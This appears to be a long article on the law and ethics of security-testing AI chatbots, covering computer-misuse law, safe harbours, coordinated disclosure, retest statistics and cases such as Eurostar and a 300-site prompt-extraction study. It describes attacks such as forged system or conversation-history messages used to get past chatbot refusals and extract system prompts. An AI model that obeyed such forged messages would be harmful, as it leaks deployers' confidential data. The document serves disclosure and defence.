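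Chatbot testers would gain almost nothing from this version. Changing a message's role label from "user" to "system" isn't scanning. A tester who had to stop at the first sign of a flaw also couldn't check whether the forged message changed the chatbot's answer, and so couldn't show the company that the flaw mattered. The plans don't cover AI agents that run tests by themselves.

In summer 2026, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the National Security Bill as forthcoming. Until a legal defence is in force, testers in Britain should assume they need consent.

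### The United States and the European Union

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they merely use permitted access for a bad purpose. This helps testers who stay inside the chat window. But the court left open whether a written rule can put something off limits when no technical barrier protects it. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether testers violate the Act by sending a chatbot forged messages that its terms of use forbid but its server accepts.

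In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Act for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reports. The policy guides federal prosecutors, but companies can still sue under the Act, and states have their own computer crime laws.

British testers have to rely on vaguer assurances. One researcher told The Record about admitting to a senior police officer that they had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest, but a company would find it hard to get insurance based on that kind of assurance.

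EU countries set their own rules. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes a Portuguese decree of 2025 that protects good-faith security work even without explicit permission. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They may not install malware or flood a system with traffic, and they must delete any data they obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed. A tester in Portugal who found a flaw like McHire's could therefore open a record to confirm it without necessarily losing protection, which the narrow British proposal would not allow.

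CyberUp, which campaigns for Britain to adopt similar protections for researchers, also lists Belgium, France, Germany and Malta as EU countries that have them. The list doesn't show which tests each country's law allows. A chatbot test can also easily involve several countries. If a tester in Lisbon messages a French shop whose vendor keeps its server in the United States, Portuguese law can't give the tester immunity in France or the United States.

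### Safe harbour for AI research

Companies can reduce this uncertainty by offering a safe harbour, which promises legal protection to people who test in good faith. Most existing safe harbours cover security flaws. They may not cover a test that looks for offensive or biased answers, because such answers often aren't security flaws.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre called for closing this gap in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). They pointed out that Congress encouraged bounties and legal protection for security research but had not done the same for research on AI safety. They also argued that AI companies discourage such research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose problems. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at these companies. The companies gave explicit permission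 through research access programmes, but chose who could join.

The proposed solution was for developers to voluntarily promise to protect clearly defined good-faith research. They had done little about this by February 2025, when *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which chatbots run, comprehensively protected outside testers.

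In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI testing as authorised, agrees not to take legal action and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also promises to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised research. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that the new text covers unintended outputs, ways around a model's safety rules and other behaviour specific to AI.

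The word "authorised" matters because a company's promise not to sue can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. If the company consents to the access beforehand, though, the access is probably not unauthorised, which removes a central part of the offence in both Britain and the United States.

The safe harbour still leaves several gaps:

- **Other companies' systems.** It covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A shop that rents its chatbot can't use it to authorise tests on the vendor's server or the provider's model.
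- **Companies that haven't chosen it.** HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for every new programme, but a company has to select the AI version itself.
- **Chatbots outside the programme.** Adopting either text doesn't add any system to the programme's scope, so a company can display the AI badge without having listed its support chatbot.
- **Disputes about good faith.** HackerOne says a company shouldn't decide this alone or withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides can't agree, they are supposed to consult common best practices, which leaves nobody to make a binding decision.

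Small differences in wording can also change which tests count as good-faith research. HackerOne's definition requires testers to avoid harm to individuals or the public. IBM (2025) uses almost the same definition but also requires testers to avoid harming IBM. A test that ran up a large bill for model use might meet HackerOne's definition but not IBM's.

### From an odd question to a stranger's record

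Chatbots make authorisation harder to judge because a tester can often get private information just by messaging them. The table lists six common tests, roughly in order of how hard they are to justify without permission.

| Action | What normally stands in the way | Whose data it may reach | A more careful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking an odd question | Nothing | Usually nobody's | Ask for something harmless |
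| Editing one's own browser request | The server's checks, if it has any | Depends on the change | Forge a harmless message in one's own chat |
| Extracting a system prompt | The model's training and instructions | The deployer's | Stop after a short excerpt |
| Changing a record number | A permission check, if one exists | Possibly a stranger's | Use two accounts of one's own |
| Guessing a default password | A login page | Everyone's that the account can open | Ask the company before trying |
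| Opening a stranger's record | Often nothing, once the earlier steps have worked | A stranger's | Stop at the first personal detail |

Asking a chatbot an odd question is normally legally safe, since the company has invited the public to type whatever they like. But under British law, the aim still matters. Someone who asks for a real customer's home address, knowing they have no right to it, is trying to get unauthorised access to data, however they word the request and whether or not the chatbot answers. A tester can learn nearly as much by asking for an invented customer's address.

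Editing a request can be an offence even though it happens on the tester's own computer and feels harmless, because the offence concerns access to the server. It doesn't require stealing data. In 2005 a London court convicted the security consultant Daniel Cuthbert after he edited a web address on a charity's donation site. He said he had done it to check whether the site was genuine.

Many edits are easy to defend, such as removing a length limit to see whether the server enforces it. A forged system message is harder to defend because it poses as an instruction from the deployer. The case against the tester is also stronger if the company has tried to prevent forgery, as Eurostar did with signatures, because the tester then has good reason to know that the company doesn't want altered messages.

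A system prompt is the deployer's data, even if its contents are often mundane. A customer who asks a chatbot for its prompt and receives it has hardly gained unauthorized access. It's different if the chatbot refuses and a tester forges a message to get around the refusal. Whether that is unlawful may depend on whether a model's refusal counts as a barrier. Refusals are unreliable barriers, but a tester can infer from one that the deployer probably wants the prompt kept private.

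Changing the record number in a request has led to a prosecution in the United States. Andrew Auernheimer was convicted in 2012 over a program that collected iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T's website by trying one identification number after another. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court didn't settle whether the method was illegal. A tester can usually avoid the question by opening two accounts and using one to request the other's record.

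Logging in with a default password is much more clearly unauthorized. The password 123456 offers almost no protection, but visitors can still see from the login page that the area behind it is private. Obeying the law also carries the greatest risk in this case. Carroll and Curry had no published way to ask permission, and if they had not tried the password, criminals might have found McHire's records first.

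A company can authorise a tester to access its computer, but its customers have not agreed to let the tester read their records or messages, and they may reasonably object. HackerOne says that authorising research in advance may help to distinguish it from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws, though the laws leave this unclear.

Even with permission, a tester should open as few records as possible, one at a time, and stop when the first personal detail appears. One record may not be enough to show whether the system exposes personal details. If half of its records contain none, as Paradox.ai suggested of McHire's, one record chosen at random has a 50% chance of containing personal details, and three have an 87.5% chance of including at least one that does.

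### Testing 300 live websites

In their study of chatbot plugins, Kaya and colleagues sent forged messages to chatbots on 300 live websites to extract the chatbots' system prompts. They chose sites that used the most popular plugin, partly because its maker ran a bug bounty. Their paper doesn't mention permission from the site owners or review by an ethics board.

The researchers took precautions. Each request included contact details, and the internet address it came from led to a public page describing the research and how to opt out. They worked only in temporary sessions, changed nothing except the plugin's logs and kept the collected data within the team.

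The team also avoided riskier tests. Asking the chatbots about their tools might have triggered one, so the team instead read the details that the plugin already leaked in its web pages and traffic. They didn't test tools that deployers had built themselves, such as order lookups, because this would have required more invasive probing. They didn't plant reviews on live sites either.

#### The case for the study

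Forging a message on a test site would have shown that the flaw existed, but not how well the attack worked against the settings real businesses use. The prompts also let the researchers base later experiments on instructions from live chatbots. The risk to each business was small because a few messages cost very little and most of the prompts were near copies of public templates.

Asking the owners first would have distorted the sample. Many small businesses would have ignored an email about prompt injection, and those who replied would probably have been more careful about security than the rest. They might also have changed their prompts before the test.

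The researchers reported the flaw to the plugin's maker, which fixed it for all its customers. The study passed peer review at a leading security conference, and the published summary of the reviews includes no concerns about the live tests.

#### The case against

The opt-out gave the owners less control than it seems to. The contact details came in a request that was part of the test, so an owner could object only after testing had begun. Many owners probably never saw the details, because this plugin sends chat requests to the vendor's server and its dashboard didn't show the forged messages.

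The precautions resemble those used in internet-wide scanning, where researchers contact huge numbers of computers to learn which services they run. Kaya and colleagues cite that work for their opt-out. But a scan usually collects information that a computer sends to anyone who connects, whereas they obtained text that the chatbots almost always withheld when asked directly.

The bounty doesn't fully resolve this objection, because a reward for finding flaws in the plugin maker's software doesn't show that the shops had agreed to anything. The maker could permit tests of its own server, and if its contracts let it control access to the prompts, its consent might even have been enough under the British Act. But the shops had written or chosen those prompts, and some may have considered them confidential.

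#### Whether the study needed 300 sites

The researchers could not have known in advance how harmless the prompts would be, and they would have collected any passwords the prompts contained. Their precautions did more to limit damage than to keep them from seeing sensitive information.

A smaller sample would have reduced that risk. The study extracted prompts from 73% of the sites. For a random sample of n sites, the usual 95% margin of error is about

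1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / n).

The margin of error is 5 percentage points with 300 sites and 9 with 100. Either sample would have shown that the flaw was serious and widespread. The larger one was more useful for measuring how often shops used each prompt template, but that is a weaker reason to test another 200 businesses without asking them.

Researchers repeating the study could begin with a few dozen sites, check the prompts for secrets and test more sites only if the extra precision would change a conclusion. They could also ask the vendor to count the templates in its records. This would avoid sending forged messages to the shops, but readers would have to trust the vendor's figures about its own product.

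## The path from finding to fix to publication

Kaya and colleagues could protect thousands of shops with one report, because the plugin's maker had a bug bounty and controlled the server that needed fixing. Other testers may have to work out which of several companies to tell, wait for that company to act, and decide how long to keep the flaw secret.

The usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which the tester reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an announced deadline. CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, helps testers and companies do this. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that they coordinate because vendors supply the fixes but aren't the only people who can find flaws, and because news of a flaw helps attackers if the companies that use the software can't yet protect themselves.

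### From first report to repair

Two international standards describe how a company should handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers its dealings with outsiders, from receiving reports to publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigation and repair inside the company. Both are older than today's chatbots, but the steps are the same for chatbot flaws.

Suppose a tester finds that a shop's chatbot accepts forged conversation histories. The tester can look for a contact in security.txt, a text file that a website can publish at a standard location. The file gives an address for security reports and a date after which it should not be trusted. The shop's address may be the wrong one here, because only the chatbot vendor can fix the flaw. The tester should report the flaw to the vendor, and tell the shop if it also needs to act.

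CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes two options for a tester who gets no reply. The tester can warn the vendor and then publish, or ask CERT/CC to help reach the vendor. CERT/CC may decline to help even with a valid report, for example because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy.

A good acknowledgement names the person responsible and gives a date for the next update. Without one, the tester can't tell whether the company is investigating slowly or has lost the report, as Eurostar did.

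The vendor then tries to reproduce the attack. A list of steps is usually enough for an ordinary bug, but a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, partly because the software picks words with some randomness. The report should therefore state how many times the tester tried the attack and how often it worked. It should also include the whole conversation and the time of each attempt, so that the vendor can find the attempts in its logs and add details the tester couldn't see, such as the retrieved passages and the model's version.

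Once the two sides have agreed on severity, or accepted that they disagree, several companies may have to share the repair. The vendor can reject forged messages, the shop can remove a tool its chatbot doesn't need, and the model provider can train the next model to resist the attack. These fixes take very different amounts of time. If the vendor's change stops the forgery completely, the tester has no reason to wait for a new model before publishing.

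### What a clean retest proves

After the repair, the tester repeats the attack. Suppose it fails ten times out of ten. As with repeated attacks, if each independent run succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With ten clean runs, p is about 26%, so an attack that still works a quarter of the time could pass the retest. The table shows how many clean runs a tester needs to support stronger claims.

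| Clean runs in a row | Highest success rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If just one of the 299 runs succeeds, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The tester also needs to know how often the attack worked before the repair. Ten failures in a row are overwhelming evidence that something has changed if the attack used to work 90% of the time, but an attack that worked 5% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time even without a repair.

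Even 299 clean runs apply only to that one attack, with the same wording and settings. A tester could instead try 20 wordings 15 times each. If the attack fails in all 300 runs, the average success rate of those wordings is probably below 1%, but any one of them could still work up to 18% of the time. The result also doesn't show whether a twenty-first wording would work.

The runs have to be independent, so each needs a new conversation, and the server mustn't return a saved answer. The model also has to stay the same. Vendors and providers can replace a model without telling the shop, and that change alone may stop an attack from working until the next replacement lets it work again. Testers should record the model's exact version where the provider offers one. A careful vendor would save the attack as an automatic test and run it again after every change to the model, the system prompt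 or the tools.

The tester should also ask what the vendor changed. Zenity suspected that Microsoft's fix for Copilot Studio mainly filtered out text resembling known injections, and a retest with the original emails wouldn't have revealed this.

Checks in ordinary code need far fewer test runs because they give the same result for the same message every time, so the tester learns more by trying different forgeries than by repeating one.

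### Why deadlines are 45 or 90 days

CERT/CC's 45-day deadline dates from 2000. According to *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000), CERT/CC planned to start publishing reports that November whether or not the vendors had a fix.

CERT/CC's 45-day deadline is a compromise. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls 45 days tough for a large organisation to meet and argues that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. But CERT/CC also rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix. In its experience, people who find flaws often feel they have to publish them to pressure the vendor if no responsible route exists. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard.

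Government Technology quoted an early critic, Alan Paller, who said that waiting for vendors helped attackers because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He was right about flaws that attackers already know, but publishing other flaws before a fix would help attackers find them.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. For example, its public table *Reporting Transparency*, last updated on 3 November 2026, lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team waits a further 30 days before publishing the details (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). The extra month is meant to let businesses install the fix before attackers learn exactly how the flaw works (ITPro, *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for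 new software flaws*).

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week of filing it, without technical details. Willis (2025), writing for the team, explains that one company's fix may protect nobody until a second company has built it into its own product and users have installed the update.

Other testers set stricter terms. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days but grants no extensions, and cuts the time to seven days if VulnCheck finds that attackers are using the flaw.

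The extra 30 days suit a chatbot plugin that each shop has to update. A vendor that runs the chatbot on its own server can protect every client at once, so the tester has less reason to delay publication after a successful retest. Deployers may still want a few days to search their logs for earlier attacks.

Lenovo, 302.ai and Meta each fixed a flaw in about four weeks, which would have met CERT/CC's 45-day deadline. Microsoft took about two months to fix a flaw in Copilot Studio, which would have missed that deadline but met Project Zero's. All four vendors fixed the flaws, so these cases are a poor guide to vendors who ignore reports. For a hosted chatbot, a tester could reasonably start with 45 days and extend the deadline if the vendor shows progress.

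A deadline for a complete fix makes little sense if the flaw is the model's general susceptibility to injection, because a complete fix may never exist. The tester can instead ask the vendor to limit the harm by a certain date, perhaps by removing one of the chatbot's tools. Publishing how the attack works but not its exact wording is also sensible, because the same wording may still work on another company's chatbot.

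### Getting a public identifier

Many flaws in hosted chatbots never get a CVE number, although the rules in force since 25 August 2026 allow one. The CVE Program has a label for flaws that exist only in hosted services, and it recommends assigning a number when a flaw could cause significant harm or when people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk. A leak that the vendor has fixed on its own server could still meet either condition, since deployers may need to check whether anyone exploited it.

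The organisation responsible for a product gets the first chance to assign the CVE number. If the flaw is already public, it has 72 hours before the request moves to another organisation. If the supplier isn't authorised to assign numbers, MITRE can do so as a last resort. MITRE writes that AI's growing capabilities have made 2026 a difficult year for everyone who produces or uses vulnerability data, so a tester may have to wait.

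Products that share flawed code also share one number, so thousands of shops using the same chatbot plugin would need only one. If nobody publishes the flaw, the organisation that assigned the number must withdraw it.

Some vendors accept reports only through a bug bounty programme whose terms forbid publication. Since August, organisations that assign CVE numbers have had to let people request one without accepting such terms, or lose the right to be first to decide whether to assign it. VulnCheck refuses to take part in programmes that prohibit disclosure.

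AI flaws without a security impact don't qualify for a CVE number. A report to one developer's safety programme, such as OpenAI's, doesn't reach other companies whose models have the same weakness. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected.

### What happens after a commissioned test

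Most findings from a commissioned penetration test never become public. The tester normally reports a dangerous flaw immediately by phone or secure message, then drafts a report on all the findings.

The client checks the draft for mistakes, such as test data reported as a customer's record, and may dispute a severity rating. An honest tester will correct factual errors and record the client's objection, but won't remove a valid finding because it is embarrassing. The client then decides whether to fix each flaw by a certain date, pass it to the vendor, or accept the risk. If the client accepts the risk, the report should name the manager who made that decision.

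The retest usually covers only the findings the client says it has repaired, so it may miss a flaw that the repair introduced.

Customers and auditors rarely see the full report because it would help an attacker. They get a short summary with the dates, the systems tested, the number of findings at each severity and how many remain open. An accurate summary can still mislead, for example by reporting no critical findings when the test left out the chatbot's refund tool. Penetration tests can also miss flaws, as Paradox.ai's did with the one that exposed applicants' records.

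A summary of a chatbot fix is more informative if it describes the retest than if it says only "prompt injection: fixed." For example, "The reported attack failed in 299 new conversations on 3 March, with this model and these tools" lets readers judge how strong the evidence is and when it will go out of date.

### When a client's secret puts other companies at risk

Suppose a bank hires a tester to attack its chatbot, which comes from a vendor with 500 other clients. Using two accounts the bank created for the test, the tester finds that the vendor's server shows one account's chats to the other. The bank's settings don't cause this, so the other clients probably have the same flaw. The tester's contract forbids sharing findings without the bank's permission.

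The tester should start by asking for that permission. The bank has a good reason to agree, because only the vendor can repair the server. The bank can report the flaw itself or let the tester report it without naming the bank. CERT/CC can also pass on a report without naming the reporter. The report needs to contain only the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, with none of the bank's transcripts or instructions.

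But the bank might refuse, perhaps because its contract with the vendor prohibited the test or because it fears that journalists will guess which client was involved. If the tester stays silent, customers of 500 other companies, who never agreed to the secrecy, could lose their privacy. But the tester promised confidentiality, and companies would be less willing to open their systems to testers who might break such promises.

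Telling a coordinator in confidence doesn't avoid the problem. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal effect of a confidentiality agreement before reporting anything. Finding the flaw again on a free trial of the vendor's chatbot is also risky, because the bank could argue that the tester knew where to look only because of the bank's test. The tester's best course is probably to get legal advice, explain the danger to the bank in writing and ask for the narrowest permission that would let the vendor fix the flaw.

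The tester and the client could avoid the dispute with a clause in the original contract. It might let the tester report a flaw in another vendor's product to that vendor ten working days after telling the client, without identifying the client. The clause should also allow publication after a deadline. Otherwise, a vendor that ignored the report could keep the other 500 clients uninformed indefinitely.

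### When the law requires notice

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to report personal data breaches, which include unauthorised access to personal data, but finding a flaw doesn't by itself create a duty to tell the authorities. The company that decides how to use the data, usually the deployer, must notify its data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

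A vendor that handles the data on the deployer's behalf must tell the deployer about a breach without undue delay. The law doesn't set a limit in hours, so a deployer should put one in the contract. The law also sets no fixed deadline for telling the people affected. Cloudflare told its customers ten days after learning of the Drift theft, and a regulator would have to decide from the circumstances whether a delay like that was too long.

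A tester's access to customer records can also count as a data breach. If a shop's logs show that only an uninvited tester saw a stranger's transcript, the shop still has to assess the risk, though the risk would be lower if the tester reported the access promptly and deleted the data. If the logs are too poor to show who looked, the shop can't assume that nobody did.

These rules may soon loosen. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Companies would have 96 hours to notify the regulator, and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its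 own position, so the 72-hour limit still applies. American states have separate laws, and Meta notified Maine under that state's law.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products, whether or not a flaw exposes personal data. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and, for an exploited vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

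The manufacturer must also inform affected users. But the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) says manufacturers don't have to report a flaw found by a hired tester or bounty hunter if there is no evidence that a malicious actor has used it.

Most chatbots on company websites probably fall outside the Act. The same FAQs exclude standalone software that runs as an online service, and so does the Commission's final guidance of July 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an app that a customer installs is a product, but one the customer reaches only through a browser isn't, unless it supports a product's functions. Heuking (2026), another law firm, reads the guidance the same way.

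The Act can therefore cover a chatbot in some cases and not the same chatbot in others. If a shop puts it in a phone app, the Act may cover the server behind it, provided the app needs the server for one of its functions and the shop designed the server or had it built under its responsibility. A standard service from an independent vendor might not meet the last condition. A plugin that a shop downloads and runs on its own server seems to be a product in its own right, so its maker could have duties that a vendor offering the same chatbot online doesn't have.

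| Event | Notice under the GDPR | Notice under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| A hired tester finds a flaw, and the logs show no misuse | None | None |
| A thief copies transcripts from a browser-only chatbot | Regulator within 72 hours unless risk is unlikely, and customers if risk is high | Probably none |
| Attackers exploit a plugin that shops have installed | From each shop whose customers' data they reached, on the same terms | Probably an early warning from the plugin's maker within 24 hours |

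The Act's remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will need a contact point for reports and a policy on coordinated disclosure. They will also have to report flaws in the components they use to whoever makes or maintains them. If the bank in the earlier example had built the vendor's chat software into its own app, it might then have to tell the vendor about a flaw in that software, whatever the terms of its contract with the tester.

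## How disclosure goes wrong

Eurostar already had a contact point for reports and a disclosure policy in June 2025, and it still lost a report about its chatbot.

### Eurostar's lost report

Most of what is known about the exchange comes from Pen Test Partners, whose tester Ross Donald found the flaws. Eurostar has told reporters much less.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Donald emails his report to the address in Eurostar's disclosure programme and gets no reply |
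| 18 June | He sends a follow-up, which also goes unanswered |
| 7 July | Ken Munro, managing partner of Pen Test Partners, messages Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn |
| About a week later | The head of security tells Munro to use the disclosure programme |
| 31 July | The testers learn that Eurostar has no record of the report |
| Undated | In the LinkedIn exchange, the head of security brings up blackmail |
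| Undated | Eurostar finds the first email and repairs at least some of the flaws |
| 22 December | Pen Test Partners publishes its findings |

Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, an extract from an article in The Register, gives the date as 31 July. City AM says only that it happened weeks after the LinkedIn message.

After Donald's first email, Eurostar outsourced its disclosure programme and opened a new page with a form. The testers' reports got lost in the move, according to Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*, a Dutch news report. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost, which only Eurostar could find out, by searching the old mailbox.

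The same Dutch report traces the mention of blackmail to Munro's request that Eurostar confirm it had received the reports. The head of security answered that some people see this as extortion. According to SiliconANGLE, the executive suggested that continued attempts to draw attention to the issue could be interpreted as blackmail. Both versions are milder than the headlines, in which Eurostar accused the testers outright, but it was still an alarming reply to a request for confirmation.

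Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the first email. It told City AM that it encourages responsible disclosure and reviews all reports carefully, and that "any issues identified during early testing were addressed promptly". It also called the chatbot an experimental service and said the company uses outside ethical hackers. The quoted statement doesn't mention the blackmail remark.

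Eurostar's use of "promptly" is hard to check without a repair date. The company may have been referring to problems it found in its own tests, and Donald didn't know whether it had been investigating before it found his email. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue. Perhaps his original attacks had stopped working and he couldn't see why.

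Pen Test Partners waited 194 days before publishing, more than twice the 90 days that Google's Project Zero allows. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have passed on 26 July, before the testers learned that Eurostar had no record of their report.

If reports normally triggered an automatic receipt with a case number, Donald would have noticed the problem much earlier, when none arrived. A company that moves its disclosure programme should also keep the old address working, transfer every open report and send a test report through both channels. A company that outsources the programme has a greater need for a named owner, because the people who receive a report may not know who can repair the flaw. Eleonora Petridou, writing for RIPE Labs, a site about internet infrastructure, describes how specialised reports passed through several stages of a general bug bounty before reaching the right team.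 Fixes were often quick, but validating reports and paying the researcher took longer than intended.

Testers can help by resending the whole report when a company refers them back to a programme they have already used. This is annoying, but it takes a few minutes and nobody has to find the first email.

### When a reminder becomes blackmail

Donald answered the blackmail remark by pointing out that blackmail requires a threat and that he had made none. In England and Wales, the offence requires more than a threat. Section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968* has four elements, and the prosecution needs all of them:

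- **A demand.** It can take the form of a request or even an offer, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Theft Act Offences*, its guidance for prosecutors. What the sender wants the other person to do doesn't matter.
- **Menaces.** The Act doesn't define the word. Juries usually decide for themselves whether a message put menacing pressure on someone.
- **A view to gain or an intent to cause loss.** Section 34 of the *Theft Act 1968* limits both to money or other property. Loss includes not getting something one might have got.
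- **An unwarranted demand.** A demand is unwarranted unless the sender believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. The test is what the sender actually believed, and if the defence raises the point, the prosecution has to disprove it.

The maximum sentence is 14 years. The table applies the four elements to messages a tester might send, assuming the tester sent the first report on 11 June and allows 90 days.

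| Message | Demand | Menaces | Gain or loss | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you receive our report?" | A request for an answer | None | None | Not blackmail |
| "We will publish on 9 September." | Arguably, to repair the flaw | Arguably | Usually not the aim | Almost certainly not blackmail |
| The same date, with an offer of paid testing | Possibly the offer | Possibly the date | The fee | Depends on how the two are connected |
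| "Pay us, or we publish." | Yes | Yes | The payment | Almost certainly blackmail |

A tester who publishes a flaw to warn a company's customers usually isn't trying to take money from the company, even if the announced date threatens it with a loss because bad publicity could drive customers away. The tester can also honestly believe that a deadline is a proper way to get the flaw repaired. That belief is easy to defend because CERT/CC and Project Zero have long used deadlines. The tester may also hope that the publicity brings in clients, but that benefit comes from publishing, whether or not the company does what the tester asked.

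Offering paid testing is much riskier. The Crown Prosecution Service gives an offer of "protection" to a business as an example of a demand. A message that describes a company's security flaw, says when the public will hear about it and then quotes a price can look uncomfortably similar. A court would presumably want to know whether paying would change anything. If the tester will publish on 9 September whatever the company buys, the offer is probably just bad judgement. If the tester would drop that date in return for a contract, the message is close to the one in the last row.

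Threatening to publish findings unless a company pays can be a crime even when publishing them would be legal. The guidance gives the example of someone who threatens to report an employee's theft to the employer unless the employee pays. Most people would think it right to tell the employer, but using the threat to get money will almost certainly be blackmail. If a company owes a tester a $500 bounty, the tester has reasonable grounds to ask for it, but threatening to publish can still be blackmail unless the tester also believes the threat is a proper way to collect the money.

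By the testers' account, Munro's LinkedIn message belongs in the first row. The head of security could have avoided the dispute by asking what Pen Test Partners wanted. Testers can reduce the risk of this misunderstanding by saying in the first email that they aren't asking for money and that no payment would change the publication date. Any discussion of paid work should wait until after publication, and preferably the company should be the one to raise it.

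### Eight plugin makers and one repair

Most companies that mishandle a report don't accuse the sender of wrongdoing. In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues sent technical write-ups to the makers of all eight plugins that accepted forged conversation histories. Four replied within three days, faster than Eurostar did, but only one fixed the flaw.

| Plugin makers | What they did about forged histories | Websites in April 2025 |
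|---|---|---|
| Most popular plugin | Replied within three days and moved the history to its server by December | About 7,600 |
| Second most popular | Replied within three days, kept the flaw and added a warning to its logs | About 3,400 |
| Two others | Replied within three days, but had not repaired the flaw | About 800 |
| Remaining four | Did not reply in that time and had not repaired the flaw | About 1,500 |

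The single repair protected about 57% of the affected websites because it fixed a very widely used plugin. Six months after the reports, about 5,700 sites still had plugins that accepted forged messages, although some of those sites' chatbots will not have been working.

The maker of the second most popular plugin had a real reason, telling the researchers that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages" and that fixing the flaw was a delicate balance. Suddenly breaking features on thousands of websites would anger many customers, few of whom would ever notice a forged message. But a workflow doesn't have to let the visitor's browser rewrite the history. Because this is a WordPress plugin, the shop's own server could make the changes and sign the result. If some shops still needed the old behaviour, the vendor could switch it off for everyone else.

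The warning is an improvement, since the plugin's logs previously showed no sign of forgery. But it appears only after the forged message has arrived, and many small shops probably don't read their chatbot's logs.

Companies were also inconsistent from one flaw to the next. One of the makers that hadn't repaired the history flaw did promptly fix another, which displayed the shop's system prompt in plain text. A different plugin, used on more than 130 sites, exposed the shop's OpenAI key to every visitor, who could have used it to run up the shop's bill. Its maker only partly fixed the problem, even after a reminder. The researchers also told the makers of the two most popular plugins about the risk from customer reviews. Neither acted, although one of them had handled the forgery report very well. Perhaps forgery looked like a bug with an obvious fix and the reviews looked like a general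 weakness of LLMs, although putting retrieved text under the right label would have been a small job.

The paper identifies the plugins only by number. This makes it harder for attackers to find vulnerable shops, but a shop that uses one of the seven unrepaired plugins can't tell from the paper that it needs to act. The paper also mentions no deadline for the makers. A publication date set in the first message would have given slower makers a reason to hurry. After that date, an advisory could have named the plugin and told shops how to protect themselves, without including a working attack. The usual channels were available, since two of the unrepaired plugins already had more than ten CVE numbers each for ordinary web flaws.

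### How testers weaken their own case

In September 2025, two researchers who call themselves BobDaHacker and BobTheShoplifter published "We Hacked Burger King", a post about a platform called "assistant" that Burger King's parent company, Restaurant Brands International (RBI), uses to manage its restaurants. The platform stored recordings of customers ordering at drive-throughs. It isn't a customer chatbot, but the dispute that followed could easily happen over one.

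Malwarebytes' *Popeyes, Tim Hortons, Burger King platforms have “catastrophic” vulnerabilities, say hackers* (2025) reports that the researchers called the flaws "catastrophic" and compared RBI's security to "a paper Whopper wrapper in the rain". CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later scored the flaws in *Restaurant Brands International assistant platform multiple vulnerabilities* (2025). One got 9.9 out of 10, because any logged-in user could obtain administrator powers over the whole platform. Four others scored between 3.4 and 5.8. "Catastrophic" was strong language but not absurd, especially since the scores for single flaws understate the danger. One of the medium-rated flaws let anybody create the account that the worst one required.

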